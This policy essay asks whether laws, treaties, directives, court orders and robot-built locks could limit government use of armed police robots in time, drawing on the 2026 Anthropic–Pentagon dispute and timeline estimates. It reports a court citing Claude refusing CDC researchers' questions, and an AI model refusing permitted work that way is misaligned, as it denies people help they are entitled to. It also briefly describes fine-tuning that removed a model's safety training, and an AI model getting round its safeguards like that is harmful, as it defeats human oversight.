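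An international mission removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria within a year, but Syria had hidden some of its weapons, and inspectors later blamed its air force for a sarin attack in 2017. The speed depended on an existing treaty with trained inspectors and on a military threat. A government that applies a treaty provisionally, before formally joining, can usually stop just by announcing that it no longer intends to join. Full members can leave too, but more slowly. The INF Treaty lapsed six months after the United States gave notice in February 2019.

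Governments can also observe a treaty they haven't ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but the US Department of Defense says both sides followed it until 1986. Either could have stopped at any time without breaking a legal obligation.

Reciprocal pledges don't require negotiation either. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's smaller nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its own and asked Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later. The two governments promised to withdraw or destroy thousands of weapons. By comparison, START, which they had signed that summer, had taken nine years to negotiate.

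The US Department of Defense calls these pledges "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that are neither legally binding nor verifiable, and American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. Such pledges are also poorly suited to limiting the use of force at home. Bush could offer something that Gorbachev wanted, but a foreign government would rarely trade concessions for another ruler's promise not to use robots against his own citizens. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met during the week of the Geneva conference, according to Antena 3, but Washington still held back from a binding treaty.

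Countries that support a treaty can negotiate one without those that object. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said after the Geneva conference that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reported. The cluster munitions talks took that long to produce a text, but the ban took another 26 months to enter into force.

The UN General Assembly offers another way around a veto, because it decides by vote. When India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban in Geneva in 1996, Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within weeks. In April 2013 the Assembly also adopted a treaty on the arms trade that Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked a few days earlier. The arms trade treaty took effect within 21 months because it needed ratification by any 50 countries, whereas the test ban still needed it from all 44 countries named in its text. A majority also supports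 negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to A News, 163 states backed an Assembly committee's call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument.

These treaties go ahead without the countries with the most weapons. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador in Geneva as saying that "Diplomats are very slow", but a faster treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind the two governments that did most to weaken the text. It could still influence them a little. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but in 2014 it adopted the ban's main rules everywhere except Korea. It dropped them in 2020 and restored them in 2022, so the effect depended on who was president.

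Members can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

A treaty can also leave a gap that later technology fills. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts some weapons whose smaller bombs each detect and attack a single target, because these leave fewer unexploded bombs behind. A weapon's ability to find its own target was therefore a reason to permit it.

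The most useful members of an agreement on police robots would be the countries that make them. In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which each agrees to restrict its own exports of missiles and parts. It is not a treaty, so nobody had to ratify it. A similar agreement on armed robots could stop a ruler who had no robot factories from buying an automated police force, whether or not the ruler consented. It would have to include China, which makes nearly all humanoid robots, and it would not restrain governments that can build their own.

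## Checks that need no new law or treaty

A defence secretary, a mayor, a company or a judge can limit armed robots without waiting for a legislature or a foreign government. Some of the measures below took only days or weeks to adopt, but many last only as long as the office that adopted them wants to keep them.

### Department directives

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems. The deputy defence secretary signed it in November 2012 without needing a vote in Congress. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. A Pentagon official announced an update in May 2022, and the deputy secretary signed it about eight months later,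 in January 2023.

The directive has lasted 14 years under presidents of both parties, although any of their defence secretaries could have cancelled it. A secretary could also avoid it without cancelling it, because the deputy secretary can waive its reviews for urgent military need. It is aimed mostly at accidents and loss of control, so a commander who deliberately sent robots to fire on protesters would be exercising the human judgment it requires. A 2010 directive is more relevant because it forbids the military to use armed drones when supporting civilian authorities at home, but it does not mention robots on the ground.

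US presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on supplying military equipment to police without new legislation. After police with military equipment confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, the Obama administration took nine months to ban federal supplies of some equipment to local police, including armed aircraft and vehicles. Donald Trump cancelled the limits in August 2017. Joe Biden restored many in May 2022, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

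A directive can also remove limits that other people have set. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and one supplier refused.

### Contract terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Military customers accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

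Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the written limits and could not see how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of the case.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On surveillance, it made the same argument Amodei makes in his essay. On autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough. The reliability argument weakens as AI improves, so a limit based on it alone might disappear just as robots became able to replace soldiers.

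Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The "supply chain risk" label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

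Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

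Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not reach or change a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

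The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in this case, unlike the one in the California case, did not require the majority to find malicious intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and cited its refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

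On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before giving his reasons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

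For now, Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other. The one it lost against still lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove its products. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost of news coverage.

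The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should decide how an army fights. A supplier that could veto operations would have dangerous power. But if suppliers have no veto, contract terms are a weak check on a government, because it can replace any supplier that insists on them. The terms would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on the same ones.

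The appeals ruling may also discourage companies from building refusals into their products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the government could now use the designation against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. These could include a manufacturer whose police robots refused unlawful orders.

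Employees of AI companies have some leverage too. Forethought suggests that researchers could pledge to boycott certain uses of their work, since companies find them expensive to replace. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic within four days of the lawsuit. Employees may have less leverage if AI takes over much of their work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seven months after he banned Anthropic, Trump signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results.

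Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). At the time, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

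The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, three months after signing the accord. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold its first board committee review by then.

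That schedule is fast compared with the time it takes to pass laws and set up agencies. But the accord concerns what AI models might do against their makers' wishes, such as hacking into other systems. It doesn't limit what a government may order a model to do, and it doesn't cover Chinese robot makers. Its auditors could be useful later if someone paid them to look for hidden loyalties in the software that runs police robots.

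### City rules

San Francisco's short-lived policy on armed police robots began as a supervisor's proposal to forbid robots to use force against people. The police department replaced that sentence with one that allowed deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. The department had no armed robots but wanted to be able to send in a robot with explosives.

The board could reverse itself within a week because the city's ordinances need two votes. At the second, on 6 December 2022, it banned deadly use of the robots and sent the question back to a committee. If one vote had been enough, the policy would have stayed in place, and opponents would have needed a new proposal to remove it.

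Other cities' limits have lasted a little longer. New York's police gave up a leased robot dog in April 2021 after complaints, and a new mayor brought robot dogs back two years later. In December 2020, New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition, but it loosened the ban in July 2022, when officials were worried about crime.

A city council can stop its own police from buying armed robots. It has no say over federal troops, and a state legislature can usually overrule it.

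### Emergency court orders

In 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops, part-time soldiers who normally answer to state governors, to several cities against the wishes of local leaders. A governor or city that objected could ask a federal judge to temporarily block the deployment.

| Deployment | Lawsuit | First order against it | Days | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 9 June 2025 | 12 June | 3 | An appeals court suspended the order the same night |
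| Portland | 28 September | 4 October | 6 | Appeals judges suspended the order, then restored it; the judge made a permanent ruling in November |
| Chicago | 6 October | 9 October | 3 | The Supreme Court left the block on deployment in place on 23 December |
| Washington, D.C. | 4 September | 20 November | 77 | An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect |

On 31 December Trump said he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and the troops he had put under federal control in those cities had gone home by early 2026. The Guard stayed in Washington, where the president commands it directly.

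Judges can sometimes act within a day. After the Portland order blocked the use of Oregon's troops, the administration turned to California's, and the judge blocked those the next evening. But a court that needs three days would rule too late to stop a coup like the attempt in Seoul, which was over in about six hours.

These orders also depended on people obeying them. When a judge told the government to stop, it appealed instead of ignoring her, and officers kept the troops back. If machines replaced the troops, a ruler who wanted to defy the court would need only a few technicians to keep them running. The orders relied on existing law as well. The Chicago case depended on how judges read the phrase "regular forces" in a statute that lets a president take over the Guard when he can't enforce the law with those forces. If Congress had given the president clear power to send robots, a judge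 might have had no grounds to stop them.

### Limits built into the machines

Designers could build limits into the robots' hardware or software, which a ruler who ignored a court would still have to defeat. Forethought proposes training AI to follow the law, requiring several people to authorise force, capping the autonomous force that one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside permitted areas.

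**Refusing unlawful orders.** Whoever lists the orders a robot should refuse would also have to decide whose interpretation of the law counts when a president and a court disagree. Testers would then need thousands of realistic cases, including unlawful orders disguised as lawful ones.

If a robot passes *n* independent trials without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it obeys fewer than one in 10,000 unlawful orders, they would need at least about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A hundred robots doing ten trials a day each would finish in a month, and simulations would be faster.

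But the result holds only for orders like those in the trials, and a plotter would look for others. Each new version of the software also needs new trials. Developers could plausibly do the testing within a year, but agreeing on which orders to test might take longer.

Training is also easy to undo for anyone who controls the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A ruler's technicians might do the same to a police robot. To prevent that, the robot would need a chip that runs only software signed by someone outside the government.

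**Several people to authorise force.** Engineers have known how to split a secret code since Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. Suppose any three of five people should be able to unlock the robots. The code is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the curve. Three points fix a parabola, so any three people can work out the code. Infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two people learn nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic with a large prime number, but the idea is the same.)

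This arrangement should work well if the five people decide independently. If each had a 20% chance of agreeing to an unlawful order, at least three of them would agree about 6% of the time. If each was unreachable 10% of the time, too few would be available less than 1% of the time. But five people who all owe their jobs to the president might almost always decide the same way. A better group might include a judge, a legislator from the opposition and a state governor.

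Locks on weapons can take decades to install. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, but the United States did not replace the last mechanical locks in its arsenal until 1987. Fitting locks to robots at the factory would be easier and might take only a year or two after a decision, because the cryptography already exists. However, a lock on police robots would have to prevent misuse by the president, whereas the nuclear locks stop officers from using a bomb without the president's approval.

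**A cap on one person's force.** If nobody could command more than 50 armed robots, a coup with 5,000 robots would need 100 commanders, and controlling South Korea with a million would need 20,000. Any of them could refuse. The cap requires a register of robots and commanders, and robots that check who is giving the order. A ruler could cheat by giving 100 commanders' passwords to one loyal aide, so the robots would need to check a fingerprint or face as well. Armies would dislike a low cap because the extra commanders would cancel out much of the labour that automation saves.

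**An off switch held by a court.** Robots' permission to use force could expire unless a court renewed it. This would be safer than a switch that sends a stop signal, which a ruler could block. If permission lasted 24 hours, a ruler could still seize a parliament before it ran out. If it lasted one hour, a lost connection could leave police without working robots during a riot, and an enemy could disable the robots by attacking the court's computers. The court would need a judge on duty at night and its own secure link to the robots. Military robots abroad would need different rules, which a ruler might exploit by bringing them home, so the robots would need geofencing to detect their location.

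A manufacturer can quickly install or remove a limit of this kind, as the Chinese drone maker DJI has done. In January 2015 one of its small drones crashed on the White House lawn, and within days DJI announced a software update that would stop its drones from flying over central Washington. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

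### What one office can adopt, it can usually revoke

| Measure | Time to adopt | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | About 8 months for the 2023 revision | The defence secretary or deputy | One signature; nobody has done it |
| Federal limits on police equipment | 9 months | The president | First day in office, in 2025 |
| Anthropic's contract limits | Part of each agreement | The customer, by changing supplier | 3 days from ultimatum to ban |
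| White House accord | Signed in a day; first deadlines 3 months later | Each company | At any time |
| San Francisco's robot policy | One vote, with a second still to come | The same board | 1 week |
| Court orders on troops | 3 to 77 days | A higher court | Hours, in the Los Angeles case |
| DJI's no-fly zone in Washington | Days | DJI | One software update |

Most of the quick measures are as easy to revoke as to adopt, because nobody else has to agree to either step.

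Court orders partly avoid this problem. The Chicago order took three days, but the president could not cancel it himself and had to persuade other judges to do so. San Francisco's police could not restore their policy either, because the decision belonged to the board. A quick check is therefore more useful when the person it restrains does not control it. A defence secretary's directive to his own department is weak by that standard, however well worded, while a lock whose codes are split among a judge, a governor and an opposition legislator is strong.

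A ruler who planned to use robots against his own people would have reason to cancel the directive on autonomous weapons. The directive has outlasted many agreements that were harder to reach, including New START, but that is partly because no defence secretary had much reason to cancel it.

Even if a ban on using armed robots at home is easy to revoke, revoking it publicly would warn legislators, judges and officers that someone might be planning to use them, possibly months before the robots were ready. A secret waiver would give no warning, so a directive would be more useful if it required every waiver to be published, though a secretary could drop that rule too. Quick measures can also help with slower ones. For example, senators copied the Pentagon's review process into their defence bill.

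A rule is harder to undo when many separate bodies adopt it. If several states, a few dozen cities and the main manufacturers all required two people to authorise force by a police robot, a president would have to defeat or persuade each of them separately. State and city rules would not bind federal troops, so the manufacturers' locks would matter most there. After the Anthropic ruling, the Pentagon could try to exclude any company that insisted on those locks.

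## Which checks could be ready in time

A check on power can miss its deadline in two ways. Its supporters may never get it working, or they may get it working only after a ruler already has the robots. The chance that it is ready in time is therefore one probability multiplied by another:

chance of being ready = chance that anyone ever completes it × chance that its build time is shorter than the window, if someone does complete it

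No published study seems to compare these timelines for robots and checks on power, so I calculated the results below myself. I took the build times from the historical cases and the lags from the forecasts, but the chances of completion are mostly guesses.

### Counting the attempts that failed

The average time that past bills took to pass is a poor guide to whether a new check could be ready in time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI provisions took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. A provision on AI training for government purchasing staff took 445 days, and one on research fellowships at the National Weather Service took 664. These figures leave out bills that Congress didn't enact, so they don't show how likely a bill is to pass, and Congress enacts fewer than one in 60. They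 also can't go much above 700 days, because bills lapse at the end of each Congress.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty after 13 years, so the build time for this check is more than 13 years. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* because they know only its minimum length. An average that leaves out the talks ignores that information.

Counting failed and unfinished attempts raises the estimate of how long arms-control treaties take. The nine treaties on the list that entered into force did so a median of 8.5 years after reaching the agenda. Of the other three attempts, START II failed, the Comprehensive Test Ban is still not in force after 72 years, and the talks on autonomous weapons are unfinished. Each has either failed or already lasted longer than most of the successes, so ranking them near the slow end raises the median for all 12 to about 10.5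 years. The real figure is probably higher, because the list consists mostly of treaties that governments signed and omits proposals that nobody negotiated.

The build times below are for completed checks only, because the chance of completion already accounts for failed attempts. Including failures in the build times too would count them twice.

### A worked example

Nobody knows exactly how long a check will take to build or how soon robots could replace soldiers and police, so each needs a range of possible values. A lognormal distribution suits durations because it excludes negative values and makes taking more than twice the median time as likely as taking less than half of it. The natural logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.8, about two thirds of outcomes fall between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median. For a check with a median build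 time of four years, that range is 1.8 to 8.9 years.

W is the median window and B is the median build time. If the two vary independently, the chance that a check is finished within the window is

Φ( ln(W/B) / (0.8 × √2) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The formula includes √2 because both durations are uncertain. For a two-year window and a four-year build time, ln(2/4) is −0.69. Dividing by 1.13 gives −0.61, and 27% of a bell curve lies below that.

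| Median build time | Two-year median window | Four-year median window |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 97% |
| 1 year | 73% | 89% |
| 4 years | 27% | 50% |
| 10 years | 8% | 21% |

These numbers must then be multiplied by the chance that the check is ever completed. If the supporters of a four-year check have a 30% chance of ever completing it, the chance that it is ready within a two-year window is 0.3 × 0.27, or about 8%.

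A check with a median build time of four years still has a 27% chance of being ready before robots with a median arrival time of two years, because the build may go unusually well or the robots may arrive unusually late. Comparing only the medians would miss this. The chance depends on the spread, and would fall to 11% if both spreads were 0.4 instead of 0.8.

The assumption that the window and the build time are independent is also doubtful. Fast AI progress might shorten the window and help legislators work faster, so short windows and short build times would tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the four-year check's chance of being ready in time falls from 27% to 19%, because a long window and a quick build coincide less often. The one-year check's chance rises from 73% to 81%.

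### The inputs

A head start of four years is roughly the middle, in proportional terms, of the planning range of two to ten years. Adding each of the three lags to those four years gives work that starts today a median window of 6 years in the fast case, 9 in the middle case and 19 in the slow case. Work that starts at AGI has 2, 5 or 15 years.

| Check | Median build time | Chance of ever working | Basis for the build time |
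|---|---|---|---|
| US constitutional amendment | 6 years | 5% | Two to six years from a shock to ratification, then a statute and inspectors |
| Treaty that covers police robots | 10 years | 10% | Median of 8.5 years to entry into force, then first inspections |
| Statute that requires technical standards | 7 years | 30% | The EU AI Act's high-risk duties |
| New oversight agency | 5 years | 30% | Between the British surveillance commissioner (3 years) and the US Privacy Board (9.5) |
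| Statute with a plain ban | 3 years | 30% | The US wiretapping law of 1978 |
| Locks built into the robots | 2 years | 25% | Existing cryptography, plus time to agree on who holds the codes |
| Extra duty for an existing body | 1 year | 40% | The US audit office and surveillance court in 2008, plus time to pass the law |
| Department directive | 9 months | 60% | The Pentagon's 2023 revision |

The chances of completion assume a serious campaign. For a statute, that means a sponsor on the right committee and some support from both parties, so 30% is far above the rate for ordinary bills. The 5% for an amendment is probably generous, because Congress hasn't sent one to the states in 48 years. The rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened recently, gives about a 15% chance that Congress will send out even one, on any subject, in the next nine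 years. The 10% for a treaty is low because governments have shown little interest in limiting what they may do at home.

### The main comparison

In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 50%, "possible" means 15% to 49%, and "unlikely" means less than 15%.

| Check | Work starts | Fast lag | Middle lag | Slow lag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US constitutional amendment | Today | Unlikely (3%) | Unlikely (3%) | Unlikely (4%) | Congress hardly ever passes one, however long the window |
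| | At AGI | Unlikely (1%) | Unlikely (2%) | Unlikely (4%) | Same, and a fast build-up would probably finish first |
| Treaty that covers police robots | Today | Unlikely (3%) | Unlikely (5%) | Unlikely (7%) | Governments resist limits on their own policing |
| | At AGI | Unlikely (1%) | Unlikely (3%) | Unlikely (6%) | Same, and typical talks take twice the middle lag |
| Statute that requires technical standards | Today | Unlikely (13%) | Possible (18%) | Possible (24%) | Writing the standards takes years after the vote |
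| | At AGI | Unlikely (4%) | Unlikely (11%) | Possible (22%) | Only a slow lag leaves time to write and test them |
| New oversight agency | Today | Possible (17%) | Possible (21%) | Possible (26%) | Enough time if the appointments go smoothly |
| | At AGI | Unlikely (6%) | Possible (15%) | Possible (25%) | Appointments and clearances could use up a fast lag |
| Statute with a plain ban | Today | Possible (22%) | Possible (25%) | Possible (28%) | Existing courts can apply it, so passing it is the main hurdle |
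| | At AGI | Unlikely (11%) | Possible (20%) | Possible (28%) | Two years is short for a contested bill |
| Locks built into the robots | Today | Possible (21%) | Possible (23%) | Possible (24%) | The technology exists, but someone has to make manufacturers use it |
| | At AGI | Unlikely (13%) | Possible (20%) | Possible (24%) | In the fast case, many robots could ship without locks |
| Extra duty for an existing body | Today | Possible (38%) | Possible (39%) | Possible (40%) | Staff and clearances are already in place |
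| | At AGI | Possible (29%) | Possible (37%) | Possible (40%) | Same, with little to build after the vote |
| Department directive | Today | Likely (58%) | Likely (59%) | Likely (60%) | One official can sign it |
| | At AGI | Possible (48%) | Likely (57%) | Likely (60%) | Quick to write, if a willing official is still in office |

Waiting until AGI to start work matters most in the fast case, where it halves the chance that a plain ban is ready in time and cuts the chance for a new agency by almost two thirds. In the slow case it makes hardly any difference. The figures for work that starts at AGI are slightly too high, because they assume a lognormal distribution for the time between AGI and governments having enough autonomous weapons. That distribution rules out zero and negative values, but some governments might have enough of these weapons before AGI.

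The assumed length of the head start matters less. With two years instead of four, the chance that a plain ban started today would be ready in time in the fast case falls from 22% to 18%.

Attaching a plain ban to the annual defence bill could cut the ban's build time to about a year. In the fast case, if work started when AGI arrived, this would double the ban's chance of being ready in time from 11% to 22%. That assumes the bill's sponsors would be as willing to accept the ban as to pass it alone.

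The directive's high figures don't account for how easily an official can cancel it. If the chance of cancellation were 10% each year, a directive started today would have only about a 25% chance of being in force when robotic enforcement arrived in the middle case, instead of 59%. The slower checks are therefore still worth attempting.

Supporters can also attempt several checks at once. If four attempts each had a 22% chance of success and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 63% (1 − 0.78⁴). The true figure is lower because the same legislature would decide most of the attempts, so their outcomes would be linked.

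A check may be out of date by the time it is finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Its example is rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it runs, so a capable model may fall below the threshold and escape the rules. A ban on firing at civilians without a named person's approval should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on how the AI works.

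### Crises

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a disaster involving robots had a similar effect, checks would be built faster than the historical build times suggest.

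A crisis could make a check both faster to build and more likely to be completed. Suppose that police robots killed a crowd of protesters, and that the outrage halved the build time of a plain ban to 18 months and doubled its chance of completion to 60%. The chance that the ban was ready within a two-year window would rise from 11% to 36% if the killing happened at the start of the window, but only to 22% if it happened a year in. If the crisis was the coup itself, there would be no time left to build the ban.

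A crisis doesn't guarantee that checks will be built quickly. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. When governments act within weeks, they tend to give themselves more power, as they did with the US and German emergency laws. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects a similar danger between AGI and superintelligence, when a hasty nationalisation in the name of national security could entrench a concentration of power.

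Chesterman's example of swift action is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect less than 16 months after governments signed it. They were building on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty they had signed in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. A crisis seems to help most when people have already agreed on part of the solution.

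### AI help with drafting and negotiation

AI can already draft text quickly, and later systems might do much more for legislators and diplomats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could let AI delegates see each side's secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the deal. Better monitoring could settle the kind of arguments over verification that held up nuclear treaties for years. AI might also let countries make credible commitments, for example by building a treaty's limits into their automated armies.

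The same paper doubts that this would speed everything up. It says that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not shorten the process much, because people still have to think, meet and agree. To show the effect, it asks readers to imagine the technological change of the past century happening while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In one of its real examples, the US regulator held a meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

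Drafting was rarely the slow part in the cases above. The US Privacy Board spent three quarters of its start-up time waiting for members, and START II was delayed for years until two parliaments approved it. Using AI to draft faster wouldn't shorten the wait for a president to nominate members.

Suppose drafting and negotiation take a third of a four-year build time and AI makes them ten times faster. The build time falls to 2.8 years, and the chance of finishing within a two-year window rises from 27% to 38%. If AI also speeds up the robot factories and shortens the window to 18 months, the chance falls to 29%.

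Forethought notes that some parts of the US government are to get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted users, while legislatures often lack access and capacity. If the president's lawyers have better AI than Congress does, faster drafting could favour the people the checks are meant to restrain. Forethought therefore wants training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges, and fellowships that bring technical experts into their offices. These could be running within a year or two, and work on them can start before AGI.

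### Waiting for political will

I find this objection the hardest to answer, because most legislators have little reason to limit a robot army that doesn't exist. Amodei describes the same problem with AI in general. He thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI would reshape every area of policy, but people who looked at what it could do at the time saw something more like a consumer app. So Anthropic and others asked only for measures such as transparency laws and better data on jobs. He says the evidence of danger became undeniable only in 2026, when the AI model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage AI could do to computer security.

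Political will can also fade. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. By 2025, Chesterman writes, the British and American institutes had new names, and that year's summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought it was more of a trade show.

The main table assumes that the chance of completion is the same whenever work starts. That assumption is wrong if political will appears only once the danger is visible. Suppose a plain ban has a 15% chance of completion if the campaign starts today, but 30% if it starts at AGI. In the fast case, both campaigns then have an 11% chance of finishing in time, because the extra time gained by starting today offsets the lack of will. In the middle case, waiting until AGI gives a 20% chance, compared with 13% for starting today.

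These numbers are for each campaign on its own, but both can be run. A bill that fails today leaves behind a text, sponsors and known objections. If these halved the build time of a second attempt started when AGI arrives, its chance of being ready in time in the fast case would rise from 11% to 18%. Earlier failed bills helped the sponsors of the US wiretapping law and the War Powers Resolution in this way.

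The political will to pass a law against seizing power is also easier to find early, partly because nobody yet knows whom the law will bind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that nearly everyone in the United States might agree now that no small group should be able to seize the government. Once it is clearer which people could do so, they will have a reason to resist limits.

People who are reluctant to accept a limit now may accept one that applies later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, and reports that some researchers consider new AI treaties infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate existing bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The sign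 is meant to alert people, because each step in AI progress may look too small to cause alarm. It would make a poor legal trigger because the AI companies hold the data, but legislators could use it to decide when to introduce bills they had already drafted.

Legislators may get a little warning before any government has a large robot force. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to take off later than AI research, so legislators could see AI transform software and science first. It is unclear whether that would alarm them about robots in particular.

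### If the robots come slowly

A slow lag would remove most of the time pressure, but it would do little for a check that people are unlikely to complete. Lengthening the window from 6 years to 19 raises the chance that a plain ban is ready in time from 22% to only 28%. Doubling the chance that people complete the ban would raise the figure to 44%, even with only 6 years.

Governments have often been slow to control dangers even when they had time to act. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) puts the gap between the emergence of a weapon and its control at 68 years for chemical weapons, from 1925 to 1993, and 26 years for nuclear weapons. The chemical figure is rough, because governments banned the use of those weapons in war in 1925, so a partial check was already in place when the gap began. Chesterman points to climate change, where action is still difficult even though the crisis is slow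 and the science fairly clear. He adds that the states best able to build autonomous weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits on them.

A long lag would still help people who kept trying. If each attempt took about six years and had a 30% chance of success, three attempts in a row would take about 18 years and have a 66% chance of at least one success. This is the best argument for patience, but it depends on supporters not giving up after the first defeat.

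Nobody can know in advance that the lag will be long, and some evidence suggests it could be short. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* estimates that a fully automated economy could double every four to eight months, about twice as fast as an earlier part of the series found. That rate applies after full automation, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the first million robots could be built, but it would make later growth very abrupt.

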